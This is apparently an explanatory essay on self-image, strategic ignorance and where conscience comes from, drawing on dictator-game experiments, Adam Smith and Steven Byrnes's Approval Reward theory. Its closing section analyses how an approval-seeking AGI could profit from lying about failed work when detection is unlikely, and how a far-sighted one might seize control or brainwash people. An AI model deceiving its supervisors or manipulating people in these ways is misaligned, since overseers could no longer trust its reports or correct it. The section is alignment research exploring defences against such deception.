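Larson and Capra also tried to keep the choices secret from the researchers. Dictators took their own money from an envelope and dropped the recipient's share in a box. However, the instructions for the version with known payoffs told dictators to sign for the amount they took, using a student ID or Social Security number, so the experiment does not fully rule out that they gave to impress the researchers.

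The basic pattern also appears in a much larger sample. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 22 studies in which 6,531 participants made 33,603 decisions. About 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Being able to avoid this information lowered the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop in the original experiment.

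### How much of the avoidance is about image

Some people may not click because they are confused or not paying attention. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured this with a control version in which the dictator's payment went to a third person. These dictators could not gain from A, so they had no selfish choice to hide from themselves. Those who wanted to seem fair could look and pick the fair option without losing money.

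In six studies, between 62 and 73 percent of dictators did not look in the original game, compared with 41 to 56 percent in the control version. The difference implies that image accounts for 14 to 34 percent of the avoidance in the original game, depending on the study. Bénabou and Henkel give a range of 19 to 34 percent, which leaves out the lowest estimate. Participants were anonymous to one another, so most of this share is probably due to self-image, though some may have thought about what the researchers would conclude.

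Earlier studies compared how many people avoid the information with how many are selfish when they have it. That method would have put the share due to image at 40 to 56 percent in the five studies where Exley and Kessler could apply it. It is misleading because it counts generous people who overlooked the button as protecting their image.

People may pay less attention in the control version because none of the money is theirs. To check this, the researchers ran another version in which the dictator received both payments. Fifty-five percent did not look, almost the same as the 56 percent in that study's control version, while 65 percent did not look in the original game.

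The layout of the choice mattered more than image did. When dictators could not pick an option until they had said whether they wanted to look, avoidance in the original game fell from 65 to 21 percent. Drawing on similar results from an earlier experiment, Bénabou and Henkel suggest that people find it harder to feel altruistic after actively refusing to look. But requiring an answer also reduced avoidance, from 45 to 20 percent, in a version where the dictator had nothing to gain. Confusion or laziness better explains that drop. Larson and Capra's dictators also had to choose actively, and about half still chose ignorance, but the sample was too small to be strong evidence against the effect.

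People who overlook the button by accident can still benefit from the excuse. Hiding the payoffs raised the share of selfish choices by 20 to 28 percentage points in four of the five studies that measured this effect, and by 7 points in the fifth. Some of these dictators may not have planned to stay ignorant, but their ignorance let them take the extra money without knowing whether it hurt anyone.

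### Why deliberate ignorance works as an excuse

In *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, Grossman and van der Weele (2013) show that choosing ignorance can protect a person's image even if the judge is Bayesian, meaning one who draws correct conclusions from all the evidence. This is not obvious, because such a judge would take into account that the person could have found out.

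A simplified version of their model, using the payoffs from the original game, has three kinds of people.

| | Share of people | What the recipient's extra $4 is worth to them | When they know that interests conflict | When payoffs are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 40% | $1.00 | Choose B | Look, then choose what is best for the recipient |
| Lukewarm | 40% | $0.80 | Choose B | Don't look, and choose A |
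| Selfish | 20% | Nothing | Choose A | Half look out of curiosity, and all choose A |

The judge estimates the amount in the third column, which corresponds to *v*. Generous and lukewarm people have an image concern of 0.25, so raising the judge's estimate by a dollar is worth 25 cents to them. Selfish people do not care about their image.

When everyone knows that interests conflict, the judge infers that people who choose B value helping the recipient at 90 cents, the average for generous and lukewarm people, and that people who choose A value it at zero. For a lukewarm person, choosing B is then worth 80 cents for the recipient's sake and about 23 cents for image. The total is slightly more than the dollar that B costs, so lukewarm people choose B along with generous people, and together they make up 80 percent of people.

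When the payoffs are hidden, a lukewarm person who looks and finds a conflict will again choose B, because only selfish people knowingly choose A. They then pay a dollar for something worth 80 cents to them apart from image. A conflict occurs half the time, so looking costs them an average of 10 cents. Looking also improves their image, because the judge's estimate is 64 cents for people who don't look and an average of 90 cents for people who look and then act like a generous person. But that 26-cent difference is worth only 6.5 cents to a lukewarm person, which is less than the cost of looking, so they do better not to look.

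People who don't look get a lower estimate than the population average of 72 cents. But their estimate is still much higher than that of people who knowingly choose A, because most people who don't look would have chosen B if they had known about the conflict, and can honestly say so. As a result, only 40 percent of people choose B when interests conflict, half as many as when the payoffs are known, even though the judge's estimates are correct on average.

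The same population can also have a stricter norm, in which generous and lukewarm people look and only selfish people don't. Not looking then damages a person's image as much as knowingly choosing A. A lukewarm person who didn't look would save 10 cents but lose image worth about 21 cents, so lukewarm people look, and 80 percent of people choose B when interests conflict.

Observers seem closer to the lenient norm. In one of Grossman and van der Weele's experiments, recipients judged dictators less harshly for choosing A without looking than for choosing it knowing about the conflict. *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013) reports that outsiders who could punish dictators for unfair outcomes also punished less when the dictator had chosen not to know.

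### Avoiding information only when it matters

If people avoid information to escape a moral choice, they should be more willing to look once they have made the choice. Grossman and van der Weele tested this with the original payoffs. When dictators could look before choosing, 54 percent stayed ignorant. Among other dictators, who had to say what they would do in each version of the game before they could look, 26 percent stayed ignorant, although the information could no longer help them decide. Someone who cares only about the outcome should be more willing to look before choosing than after. Inattention does not easily explain the difference, because the button that revealed the information was on the same screen in both cases.

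In a second experiment, in Frankfurt, A paid the dictator €10 and B paid €6. Dictators had to pay €0.50 to remain ignorant, and 12 percent of the 33 did. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 28 percent. Bénabou and Henkel describe a later study by Serra-Garcia and Szech in which an envelope contained either a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Participants decided whether to open it, then chose between its contents and about $2.50 for themselves. When opening the envelope and leaving it closed were both free, slightly less than half left it closed. About 30 percent still did when leaving it closed cost them 10 cents. Laziness cannot explain why some people in both experiments paid to avoid information.

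The people who chose ignorance may have been avoiding guilt rather than a lower opinion of themselves. The Frankfurt researchers asked 11 people why they had chosen ignorance when it was free. Three said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid having to be nice. Social image also played some part, since three participants who had knowingly made the selfish choice claimed in the questionnaire that they had not known.

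The model also predicts more ignorance when generosity costs more, since looking is then more likely to lead to an expensive good deed. *Inconvenient Truths* (van der Weele, 2013) found this pattern. But the size of the benefit to the recipient had little effect, which fits the model less well. A lukewarm person should be more willing to look if the recipient stands to gain $8 instead of $4, because helping is then more worthwhile.

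### When people believe their own excuses

Ignorance is even more useful if the judge is naive. In the example, suppose the judge ignores that people could have looked, and so assigns the population average of 72 cents to everyone who didn't. The average estimate across the population then rises from 72 to 76 cents, so people think somewhat too well of themselves.

Naivety also undermines the stricter norm. Even if only selfish people fail to look, a naive judge still assigns a value of 72 cents to anyone who doesn't look. A lukewarm person who stays ignorant then loses only about 3 cents' worth of image, while looking would cost 10 cents. Lukewarm people therefore stop looking, and the norm collapses.

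Bénabou and Henkel argue that people are at least partly naive about their own self-deception. In several studies, people who remembered events in a self-serving way ended up overestimating their intelligence or professional ability. Other people used fairly transparent excuses for selfish outcomes and felt less responsible for them.

This may help explain why moral appeals sometimes fail. Vu suggests that strongly moral language threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to look away, though researchers have not yet tested this systematically. Vu also suggests that making the ethical option the default may work better.

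### Risk, shared blame and delegation

People can also know all the facts and still use them as an excuse. For instance, someone can justify keeping their money by saying that a charitable gift might not achieve anything.

A researcher can test whether risk is a real objection or an excuse by checking whether people still object to it when their own money is not at stake. Suppose someone considers a 90 percent chance of $10 for a charity as good as a certain $8 for it. If they also value a certain $8 for the charity as much as $4 for themselves, they should choose the risky donation over $3 for themselves. If they take the $3, they are giving the risk more weight because it gives them an excuse to keep money.

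In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Christine Exley found that people were more put off by the risk that a charity would get nothing when the alternative was money for themselves than when it was another payment to the charity. A general dislike of risk cannot explain this difference, because it should affect both kinds of choice.

Sharing responsibility provides another excuse. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version of Dana and colleagues' game with two dictators, in which the recipient got the bad outcome only if both dictators chose it. Each was much more likely to make the selfish choice than a dictator acting alone. Each can tell themselves that the other could have prevented the bad outcome. A dictator may also expect the other to be generous and so think a selfish choice will do no harm, which is reasonable if that expectation is accurate.

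Some people avoid the decision. Bénabou and Henkel describe a 2006 experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes in which dictators first decided how to divide $10 with a recipient. They could then take $9 and leave, and the recipient would never know about the game. About 28 percent did so. A fully selfish person would have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who wanted to share would have stayed to do it. The dictators who left may have wanted to avoid feeling selfish, but they may also have wanted to avoid the recipient's judgment, since the recipient would otherwise have seen the division.

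Delegation lets people benefit from a selfish act that someone else carries out. In a 2010 experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, some participants divided money with a recipient themselves, while others chose an agent to do it for them. Recipients got less when agents decided. Participants who used agents tended to pick ones who shared little, yet they felt less responsible than those who divided the money themselves. An agent who wants to be hired again has a reason to share little, so neither the agent nor the employer has to feel that the decision was entirely their own.

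The agent can also be a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues studied people who earned more if they reported higher die rolls. Nearly everyone was honest when reporting the rolls themselves. People cheated more when they delegated the reporting to an AI system, especially if they could give it a general goal, such as making more money, instead of telling it exactly what to report. A vague instruction lets someone profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one. Self-image is a natural explanation, but people may also have thought that others would find it harder to blame them for a vague instruction.

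### Remembering oneself as generous

Besides forgetting their motives, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can protect their self-image by misremembering what they did.

Bénabou and Henkel report that participants in a study by Carlson and colleagues remembered giving more in dictator games than they really had. In another study, by Saucet and Villeval, people recalled their choices more accurately when they had picked the fair option. Poor memory alone should not produce mistakes that consistently favor the person remembering. In both studies, the bias disappeared when a computer made the choice at random, so that a selfish outcome did not reflect on the participant.

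People can apparently still recover such memories if they have enough reason to. Zimmermann (2020) gave participants an IQ test and then an imperfect signal of how they ranked in a group. Right after the signal, those with bad news lowered their estimates of their rank about as much as they should have. Among participants asked a month later, those who had received bad news had barely lowered their estimates, while good news still had a strong effect. But when Zimmermann unexpectedly multiplied the reward for accuracy by ten, participants took the bad news into account much more.

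This bias also persists despite repeated feedback. Huffman and colleagues asked roughly 230 store managers to recall their rank in an earlier performance contest. The managers' pay depended partly on these ranks, the company had told them the results, and the researchers paid them for accurate answers. Even so, about 56 percent remembered a better rank than they had achieved, and only 24 percent remembered a worse one. The managers with the most flattering memories also tended to be the most optimistic about their future rank.

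If the facts are too clear to forget, people can change what they think the facts mean. In a push-up contest held by van der Weele and von Siemens, participants who did badly later gave less weight to push-ups as a measure of fitness, or to fitness as part of their self-image, than those who did well. Similarly, someone could remember turning down a charity and decide that giving to it is weak evidence of good character.

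### When the judge shares the actor's interests

People benefit from excusing their own conduct, and experiments with financial advice show how this can affect their judgment even when they look at all the evidence. Bénabou and Henkel describe a study by Gneezy and colleagues in which advisers recommended one of two investments to a client. One investment paid the adviser a commission but was worse for the client. Advisers recommended it more often if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned about it afterwards. The commission was the same in both cases, so greed alone does not explain the difference.

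The advisers also seem to have believed their own advice. Those who learned about the commission first were more likely to choose the same investment for themselves. The order mattered only when the investments' risks made it debatable which was better. When one was clearly better, advisers could not easily persuade themselves otherwise.

People do not reliably guard against this bias when they have the chance. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see their commission or the quality of the product first. Half chose to see the commission first, and they gave more self-serving recommendations. Some may have been curious about the money, but choosing the order themselves did not make them more careful.

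The bias is weaker when people expect to find out the truth. Drobner (2022) found that people responded more to good news than to bad news about their IQ, especially if they did not expect to learn their actual rank. Participants in Coutts (2019) knew that they would learn the truth at the end and showed no such bias. These experiments were about ability rather than morality, but a person who has been selfish may have even less reason to expect a correction, since often nobody else knows what happened.

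People's judgment of themselves seems to work fairly well when they have clear facts in front of them. Most dictators gave up a dollar when they knew that the recipient would otherwise lose four. Even when people could avoid learning how their choice affected the recipient, about 60 percent in the combined studies did not. But self-judgment is much less reliable when people can decide what to find out, when the facts are open to interpretation, or when no one will ever correct them. Correcting the bias would not be enough to fix this, because generous choices fell by half in the hidden-payoff example even though the judge's estimates were right on average.

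People's mistakes about their own conduct also tend to favor them, so a clear conscience is weak evidence that someone behaved well if they could have avoided finding out what they had done. Guilt is usually better evidence that someone behaved badly, because people would rather believe they behaved well.

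## Where the inner judge comes from

Models of self-image leave open where people get the standards by which they judge themselves. Self-approval may reflect other people's approval. In that case, private good deeds depend on what a person's friends and neighbors admire, and people might do fewer of them if others' opinions stopped mattering. But if people have standards of their own, self-approval could keep someone honest even in a group that admires cheating.

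The psychologist Greenwald separates three audiences for self-evaluation: other people, oneself, and the groups whose norms a person wants to live up to. In practice they are hard to tell apart, because people learn to judge themselves while others are judging them.

### Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith thought that conscience begins with other people's judgments but can become independent of them. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he wrote that someone who grew up entirely alone could no more judge their own character than the beauty of their own face, because they would have no mirror. Living among others provides that mirror, since people notice that others approve or disapprove of them and start to look at their own conduct from the outside. But real observers are often biased or badly informed, so people learn to imagine one who knows the facts and has nothing to gain,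 whom Smith called the impartial spectator.

Smith also distinguished wanting praise from wanting to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise whether or not anyone gives it. Suppose someone returns a lost wallet anonymously, and the owner mistakenly thanks a neighbor. The finder is praiseworthy, but the neighbor gets the praise. In the social-image model, the neighbor is better off than the finder because only observers' beliefs count. Smith thought that only shallow people take much pleasure in praise they know they have not earned.

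Smith thought the desire to be praised and the desire to deserve praise were partly linked, because people who are unsure of their own merit look to others for reassurance. He observed that mathematicians, who can be certain of their results, care little about how the public receives their work, while poets, who can never be so certain, worry a great deal. He also conceded that an innocent person whom everyone blames may begin to doubt their own judgment.

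Imagining an impartial, better-informed spectator can help people set aside their neighbors' factual errors and gossip, but they may still give that spectator their neighbors' moral values. Smith discussed the ancient Greek custom of abandoning unwanted infants, which even philosophers defended. A Greek father could have imagined a spectator who knew everything about his case, had no stake in it, and still approved.

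### The looking-glass self and the sociometer

Later writers tied self-approval more closely to other people. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley described a "looking-glass self" in 1902. In his account, people imagine how they appear to someone else and how that person judges their appearance, then feel pride or shame. The feeling depends on who the other person is. Cooley noted that a man may boast to one acquaintance about a sharp business deal that he would be ashamed to admit to another.

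In 1995, the psychologists Mark Leary and Deborah Downs compared self-esteem to a gauge, which they called a sociometer. It tracks how likely other people are to accept or reject a person. On this view, people want to be accepted and don't value self-esteem for its own sake. A secret good deed should then raise self-esteem only by making people feel more acceptable to others.

Bénabou and Henkel cite Smith, Cooley and Leary together for the idea that other people's judgments, real or imagined, shape self-image. But the three accounts differ on what happens when a person's inner judgment conflicts with the judgment of others. Smith's spectator can side with an innocent person against the crowd. If Leary's sociometer did the same, it would give a false reading, unless the person expected the crowd to change its mind or had other people to turn to.

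### Bringing a private audience to mind

If self-judgment has a social source, it should change with the people someone has in mind. Mark Baldwin and John Holmes tested this in two experiments from 1987, summarized in McGill University's *Publications*. They asked students to picture particular people before an apparently unrelated task.

In the first study, 40 women pictured either two people they knew from campus or two older relatives. They later rated how much they enjoyed a sexually permissive story. They tended to give ratings that the people they had pictured would have found acceptable. Some evidence suggested that this effect was stronger when a small mirror made the women more aware of themselves.

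The second experiment came closer to self-judgment, as sixty men failed at a task and then evaluated themselves. Among the men the researchers had made self-aware, those who had pictured people whose acceptance depended on success judged themselves much more harshly than those who had pictured people who would accept them anyway.

In a 1990 study, Baldwin and two colleagues flashed faces too briefly for participants to notice them. Psychology graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after the scowling face of their department chair than after another person's approving face. Catholics rated themselves lower after a disapproving picture of the Pope, but not after one of a disapproving stranger, and the Pope's picture had no effect on those who practiced their religion relatively little. A reaction to scowling faces in general would not explain these differences.

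These studies deserve some caution because the 1987 samples were small and later researchers have had trouble repeating other experiments in which a brief cue changes a judgment. When many laboratories repeated a classic 1979 experiment, in which reading hostile phrases had made people see a man as more hostile, the effect was nearly zero. The 1987 results are less open to this doubt than the 1990 ones, because picturing two relatives is a stronger and more natural cue than an unseen flash. The studies are evidence that people judge themselves as they imagine others would. They don't show that this makes anyone behave better at their own expense, because none of them asked anyone to give something up.

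### A habit of being watched

People may also behave well in private without judging themselves. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that a person's reputation is at stake so often that people can benefit from acting as though it always is. Checking whether anyone could find out takes effort, and people distrust those who seem to calculate before doing the right thing. Someone who follows this rule of thumb will sometimes behave well even when their reputation isn't at stake.

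They tested the idea with anger at selfishness. Punishing a selfish person can show that the punisher is trustworthy, but sharing one's own money shows it better. So when others are watching, people who can share have less to gain from punishing. In the experiments, American participants recruited online learned about, or imagined, someone who had 30 cents and refused to give half of it to another person. Participants either rated their outrage or decided whether to pay 5 cents to take 15 cents away from the selfish person. Some also had 30 cents of their own that they could share with someone else.

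| | No chance to share | Chance to share |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage from 0 to 100, anonymous | 35.2 | 30.2 |
| Paid to punish, anonymous | 32% | 27% |
| Paid to punish, when a later partner would know | 39% | 30% |

In the anonymous versions, participants could gain nothing by looking trustworthy. Yet they were angrier, and punished more, when an observer could have learned more about them from their punishing. The differences are small, but they are unlikely to be due to chance because 8,440 people rated their outrage and 6,076 decided anonymously whether to punish.

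Participants who had kept their money might have been less angry at another selfish person because they sympathized with that person or felt hypocritical about condemning them. To test whether this explained the whole result, Jordan and Rand invited the participants in one experiment back about two weeks later and gave all of them a chance to share, to see who tended to share when they could. The earlier opportunity to share had reduced anger both among those who now shared and among those who did not, so sympathy and fear of hypocrisy cannot explain the whole result. They may still explain part of it, because the reduction was larger among those who did not share. Moral licensing cannot explain the whole result either, because it should affect only people who do the good deed.

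A habit should also weaken when people stop to think. In the anonymous game, participants who did worse on reasoning problems, or on questions about the rules, punished more if they could not share. Those who did better punished at relatively low rates whether or not they could share. When a later partner would know what they had done, both groups punished more if they could not share. The habit theory predicts this pattern, although only one of four direct tests of the difference between the anonymous and the observed games was statistically significant. The more reflective participants still reported more anger when they could not share. Perhaps they felt the same as everyone else but chose not to pay to punish.

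Habit could explain much of the good that people do in private. A tourist who hands back extra change in a shop she will never visit again may be doing what has served her well at home, where people remember how she behaves. If so, her honesty should fade as she gets used to being unobserved, or when the sum is large enough to make her think about it. Honesty that rests on self-image should be more likely to last in both cases, because she will always know what she did.

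Both explanations can be true. People could have acquired the habit out of concern for their reputation, but feel a wish to think well of themselves when they follow it. Jordan and Rand asked some participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they had cared about looking good. The average was 3.4 for looking good to themselves, 2.9 to others and 2.7 to the experimenters, and people who gave a high rating on one question tended to give high ratings on all three.

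### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed a theory in 2025 of how other people's approval turns into self-approval. It relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The reward is a number, positive or negative, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. A chess program's reward function might assign +1 for a win and -1 for a loss.

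Byrnes thinks evolution gave the human brain a reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. In his view, people learn most of what they want from experience with such rewards. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AI with general abilities that would learn in the same way, but programmers would write its reward function. Byrnes studies human social drives partly to find out what those programmers should write.

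Byrnes calls one of these drives Approval Reward. In its basic form, it requires a real encounter. A person's brain produces a positive reward when someone they like or admire feels good while thinking about or dealing with them, and a negative reward when that other person feels displeased. Both rewards are stronger the more the person likes the other and the more important the encounter feels. Byrnes uses this to explain why 13-year-olds copy the tastes of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds.

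People can also get a weaker version of the reward by imagining the encounter, just as the thought of a spider can frighten someone. Imagined approval is available at any moment and takes no effort, so people come back to it constantly. Byrnes guesses that some do so 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. For example, when someone he respects compliments one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, and he eventually realized that he was picturing that person enjoying each paragraph.

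In this theory, pride is the pleasure of imagining other people's approval. Someone whose friends admire honesty can feel proud of returning a wallet that nobody saw them find, because they briefly picture how those friends would react.

Self-image draws on social image, because thinking about oneself partly means seeing oneself from the outside, which brings to mind how one looks to others. Desires that look good to others come to feel like one's own, and those that look bad feel more like unwanted urges. Byrnes imagines a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and laugh at readers, she will say she was too addicted to her book to go for her walk. If they admire readers, she will say restlessness kept her from her book. Her friends' tastes also affect which activity she uses willpower to do, and which desire she would strengthen if she could.

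Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain circuit behind this is in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He suggests that one group of neurons there is active toward friends and another toward enemies, by analogy with known groups that control hunger and fullness. Nobody has found these neurons. Most of his evidence is everyday examples and introspection that fit the theory, but he also used them to build it. He suggests that Approval Reward is very weak in many sociopaths, and mentions one who describes having no stable sense of self. A better test would measure how strongly many people react to others' approval, then check whether those who react least also feel the least pride in what they do alone.

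Approval Reward also can't explain by itself why people began to punish wrongdoers. If nobody had ever punished a liar, punishing one would not show that a person valued honesty, so it would not win approval. When a reader raised this objection, Byrnes suggested that people first got angry at those who got in their way, and that others learned to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about. Getting angry at the right things could then win approval. This would fit Jordan and Rand's finding that people are angrier when their anger would reveal more about them.

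### Pride and status

A more cynical view is that people who take pride in their private conduct are really seeking status. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson argue that people often hide selfish motives from themselves, because someone who believes in their own good intentions is more convincing. Byrnes disagrees for several reasons.

Byrnes doubts that status could be an innate goal, because each person learns the concept from scratch and genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of brain activity will represent it. Genes could more plausibly attach a reward to something simpler, such as a friend's pleasure while the friend is paying attention to you. Byrnes thinks built-in self-deception is implausible for a similar reason. He compares it to changing the code that trains an image-recognition program so that the program misidentifies only the tires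 of one model of car. If evolution could not have produced such a specific blind spot, we have more reason to believe people who say they are not trying to impress anyone.

He also points to cases where pride and status conflict. People sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone around them to despise them for it. They may also care what a historical figure or a cartoon character would think, neither of whom can raise their status.

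The arguments about genes depend on Byrnes's view that the brain learns nearly all its concepts from experience, which many evolutionary psychologists reject. They are also about what people want, not why evolution made them want it. Approval Reward may well have evolved because well-liked people got more help and better partners. So the cynical view could be right about why pride evolved but still misdescribe what motivates a proud person.

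The cases of principle are more persuasive, but they expose a weakness in the theory. If the imagined admirer can be anyone, living, dead or fictional, Approval Reward seems able to explain almost any good deed. Researchers could reduce this problem by choosing the audience themselves, as Baldwin and Holmes did, and testing whether people give up more money in private for whatever that audience admires.

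On Byrnes's account, self-approval derives from other people's approval and can combine the influence of many people. It can also last a long time, so a person may keep to a standard after losing touch with everyone who taught it to them. But Byrnes thinks it plausible that the reaction would gradually fade in someone who spent long enough alone.

### Judges who infer and judges who react

Self-approval can work in two ways. In the economists' models, people infer what kind of person they are from their own acts, which is possible only if there is a gap in their self-knowledge, such as a forgotten motive. For Smith and Byrnes, people picture their act as someone else would see it, and they feel approval or disapproval. They don't have to learn anything new from that reaction. Smith's spectator already knows the motive because the person imagining the spectator knows it.

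The uniform example shows why the difference matters. The deed costs 0.8, and 40 percent of people do it privately if they put a weight of 0.4 on their self-image and will forget their motives. Now suppose instead that people don't care what the deed reveals about them, but imagining an admired person's approval of it is worth 0.2 to them. Everyone with a *v* above 0.6 does the deed, which is again 40 percent. If people knew their own altruism perfectly, the share who act would fall to 20 percent in the first case, because they would learn nothing about themselves from the deed. It would stay at 40 percent in the second, because the imagined approval depends only on the act.

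Payment weakens an inference from a deed, even when the payment is respectable, because it offers another explanation for the deed. But it weakens an imagined observer's reaction only if that observer thinks less of people who do the deed for money.

Reacting to one's own act with pride or shame requires attention, so someone too busy or too tempted to picture how the act would look feels neither at the time. This could explain why students in Falk's experiment were less willing to give someone a shock when they could see their own faces, and why a bracelet that would remind people of their gift two weeks later did not make them more generous. Cueva and Dessí found that drawing attention to self-image had its largest effect on people who were only moderately sure of themselves, which is better evidence for inference.

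People can choose to stay ignorant under either kind of judgment. In the hidden-payoff game, a dictator who does not click to reveal the stranger's payoff avoids clear evidence of being selfish, and also avoids picturing the stranger losing four dollars so that they can gain one. They would still feel ashamed only if they imagined someone watching them decide not to look.

People who infer their own character can misread the evidence about themselves, while people who react to an imagined audience can imagine the wrong one. Smith's spectator is impartial, but the observers in Byrnes's theory are friends and idols, who may admire loyalty to the group more than honesty toward outsiders. A man who cheats a stranger to benefit his friends might therefore feel proud even though he knows exactly what he has done.

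Most people probably both react as if someone were watching and draw conclusions about their own character from what they do. A father who shouts at his child may wince at once, as if someone had walked in, and later lie awake wondering what kind of father he is. He might still wince even if he knew himself perfectly and had nothing to wonder about.

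## Whether self-approval could keep an AGI honest when unobserved

Steven Byrnes studies pride partly because he wants to know how to give a brain-like AGI good motives. People could check only some of what such a system did, and less of it as the system came to know more than they did. If it took pride in being honest, it might stay honest where nobody could check. The argument that this could work has four premises:

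1. An AGI that wants people's real approval has a reason to deceive them.
2. Some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out.
3. Programmers could build something similar into an AGI, because an imagined judge who assesses each plan in advance would reject a plan to deceive.
4. The judge would stay sound as the AGI gained power and knowledge.

Byrnes explores this idea, but in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he says that he expects even his favorite approach to fail, though the alternatives seem worse to him.

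### Why wanting approval can lead to deception

An AGI that wants people to approve of its work can do good work or make bad work look good. Suppose it has written a program that does not do what its supervisor asked for. Admitting this earns approval worth 2 to the AGI. Claiming success earns 10 if the supervisor never finds out and costs 40 if she does. If the probability of being caught is *p*, the lie is worth

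10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*.

This is more than 2 whenever *p* is below 16 percent. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever a convincing false claim earns more approval than an honest admission. Lying then earns more approval on average if the chance of being caught is low enough, and a more capable AGI will more often be able to make it that low.

If the supervisor approved of admitting failure as much as succeeding, approval would give the AGI no reason to write a program that works.

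An AGI that looks further ahead may be more dangerous. Byrnes argues that an AGI seeking approval in the short term will try to please and convince people, while one seeking it in the long term may try to take over and brainwash them. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might even alter people's brains so they could admire it more than anyone can now admire anything.

### Honesty when nobody could find out

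Byrnes believes that some people take enough pride in a virtue to act on it even when they are confident that nobody will ever know. In a reply to a reader of *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he adds that it doesn't matter to him how common this is, because if even a few people sometimes do it, a brain can do it, and he can try to work out how.

The experiments on self-image partly support this premise. Students in Falk's experiment were less willing to give someone an electric shock for €8 when they could see their own faces. But the sums are small, and participants may never be quite sure that nobody will find out. Some private honesty may also be habit. Jordan and Rand argue that people act as if their reputation were always at stake because it takes effort to check whether it is. An AGI that could instantly estimate its chance of being caught would have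 little use for such a habit.

Another possibility is that a slight fear of exposure keeps people honest. Byrnes considers whether this is true of him. He thinks he is more scrupulous about honesty than most people, and when he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. He presents a debate about what this means between a pessimist and an optimist, who each express part of his own view.

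The pessimist says that people picture getting caught only because it is at least slightly plausible. People with similar amounts of power cooperate because they can expose and shame one another. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could detect, so the idea of getting caught would seem absurd to it and nothing would stop it from lying.

The optimist replies that Byrnes's main fear seems to be failing to be honest and correct, because he takes pride in being both, rather than being exposed. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. But disagreeing with people in public barely bothers him when he is confident that he is right, even though he knows they will think less of him. Failing in public is worse for him, but he also minds failing in private.

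In the example of the faulty program, this difference matters most when *p* is small. Suppose that lying also causes the AGI something like a pang of shame. If the pang comes from picturing being caught, it fades as getting caught becomes unlikely, and the AGI lies. If the pang comes from pride, it is just as strong when *p* is zero. A pang worth 10 would reduce the value of the lie to −50*p*, so the AGI would admit failure whenever it had any chance of being caught. With a pang worth 5, it would still lie whenever *p* was below 10 percent. Pride therefore has to be strong to keep an AGI honest, and stronger if the AGI has more to gain by lying.

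Byrnes's reply is evidence about one person, who describes himself as more neurotic than most. A reader suggested that his confidence in public disagreements might still depend on reputation, because someone who is right can expect others to agree eventually. That could explain why he doesn't mind disagreeing, but not why he worries about a lie the listener would easily forgive.

Byrnes's optimist also mentions people who care what a cartoon character would think of them. This argument is stronger because a cartoon character cannot catch anyone lying, and nobody would try to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them.

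The pessimist answers that this kind of pride may not last without some real approval or some real chance of getting caught. People do start to behave badly or irrationally when they lose contact with others or gain unchecked power over them. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee is only one example, and Byrnes concedes that his power was not absolute. The optimist adds that if people do need contact with others to stay honest, programmers might be able to find out why and remove that need from an AGI.

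Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right setup. An AGI that only feared getting caught would be dangerous, because it would wait for a plan that was very unlikely to fail.

### A judge that assesses plans in advance

The third premise builds on work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed "approval-directed agents" in the 2010s. In *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, he imagines an AI, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not normally rate anything, so he can be away while Arthur works.

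Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits what Arthur can do. In chess, Arthur might pass over a brilliant move because Hugh would not see the point of it. Christiano thinks this limit is less strict than it sounds. The Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can spend hours on each decision and use powerful computers or many assistants. He can also rate the small steps in Arthur's thinking, such as which chess moves to explore.

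Rating the small steps also matters for honesty. An AI that searched for the action Hugh would rate highest might find a bad one that he would rate highly by mistake. If Hugh's expected approval also guided how Arthur thinks, Arthur would not look for such mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of looking for them.

Christiano expects errors in this design to do less harm than errors in an AI's goals. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do sloppy work, which people would soon notice. An AI with the wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide it.

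Hugh would still have to choose a rating scale that reflects how bad each mistake would be. Christiano gives the example of a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives needless waiting a 0.995, Arthur waits because waiting has the higher expected rating.

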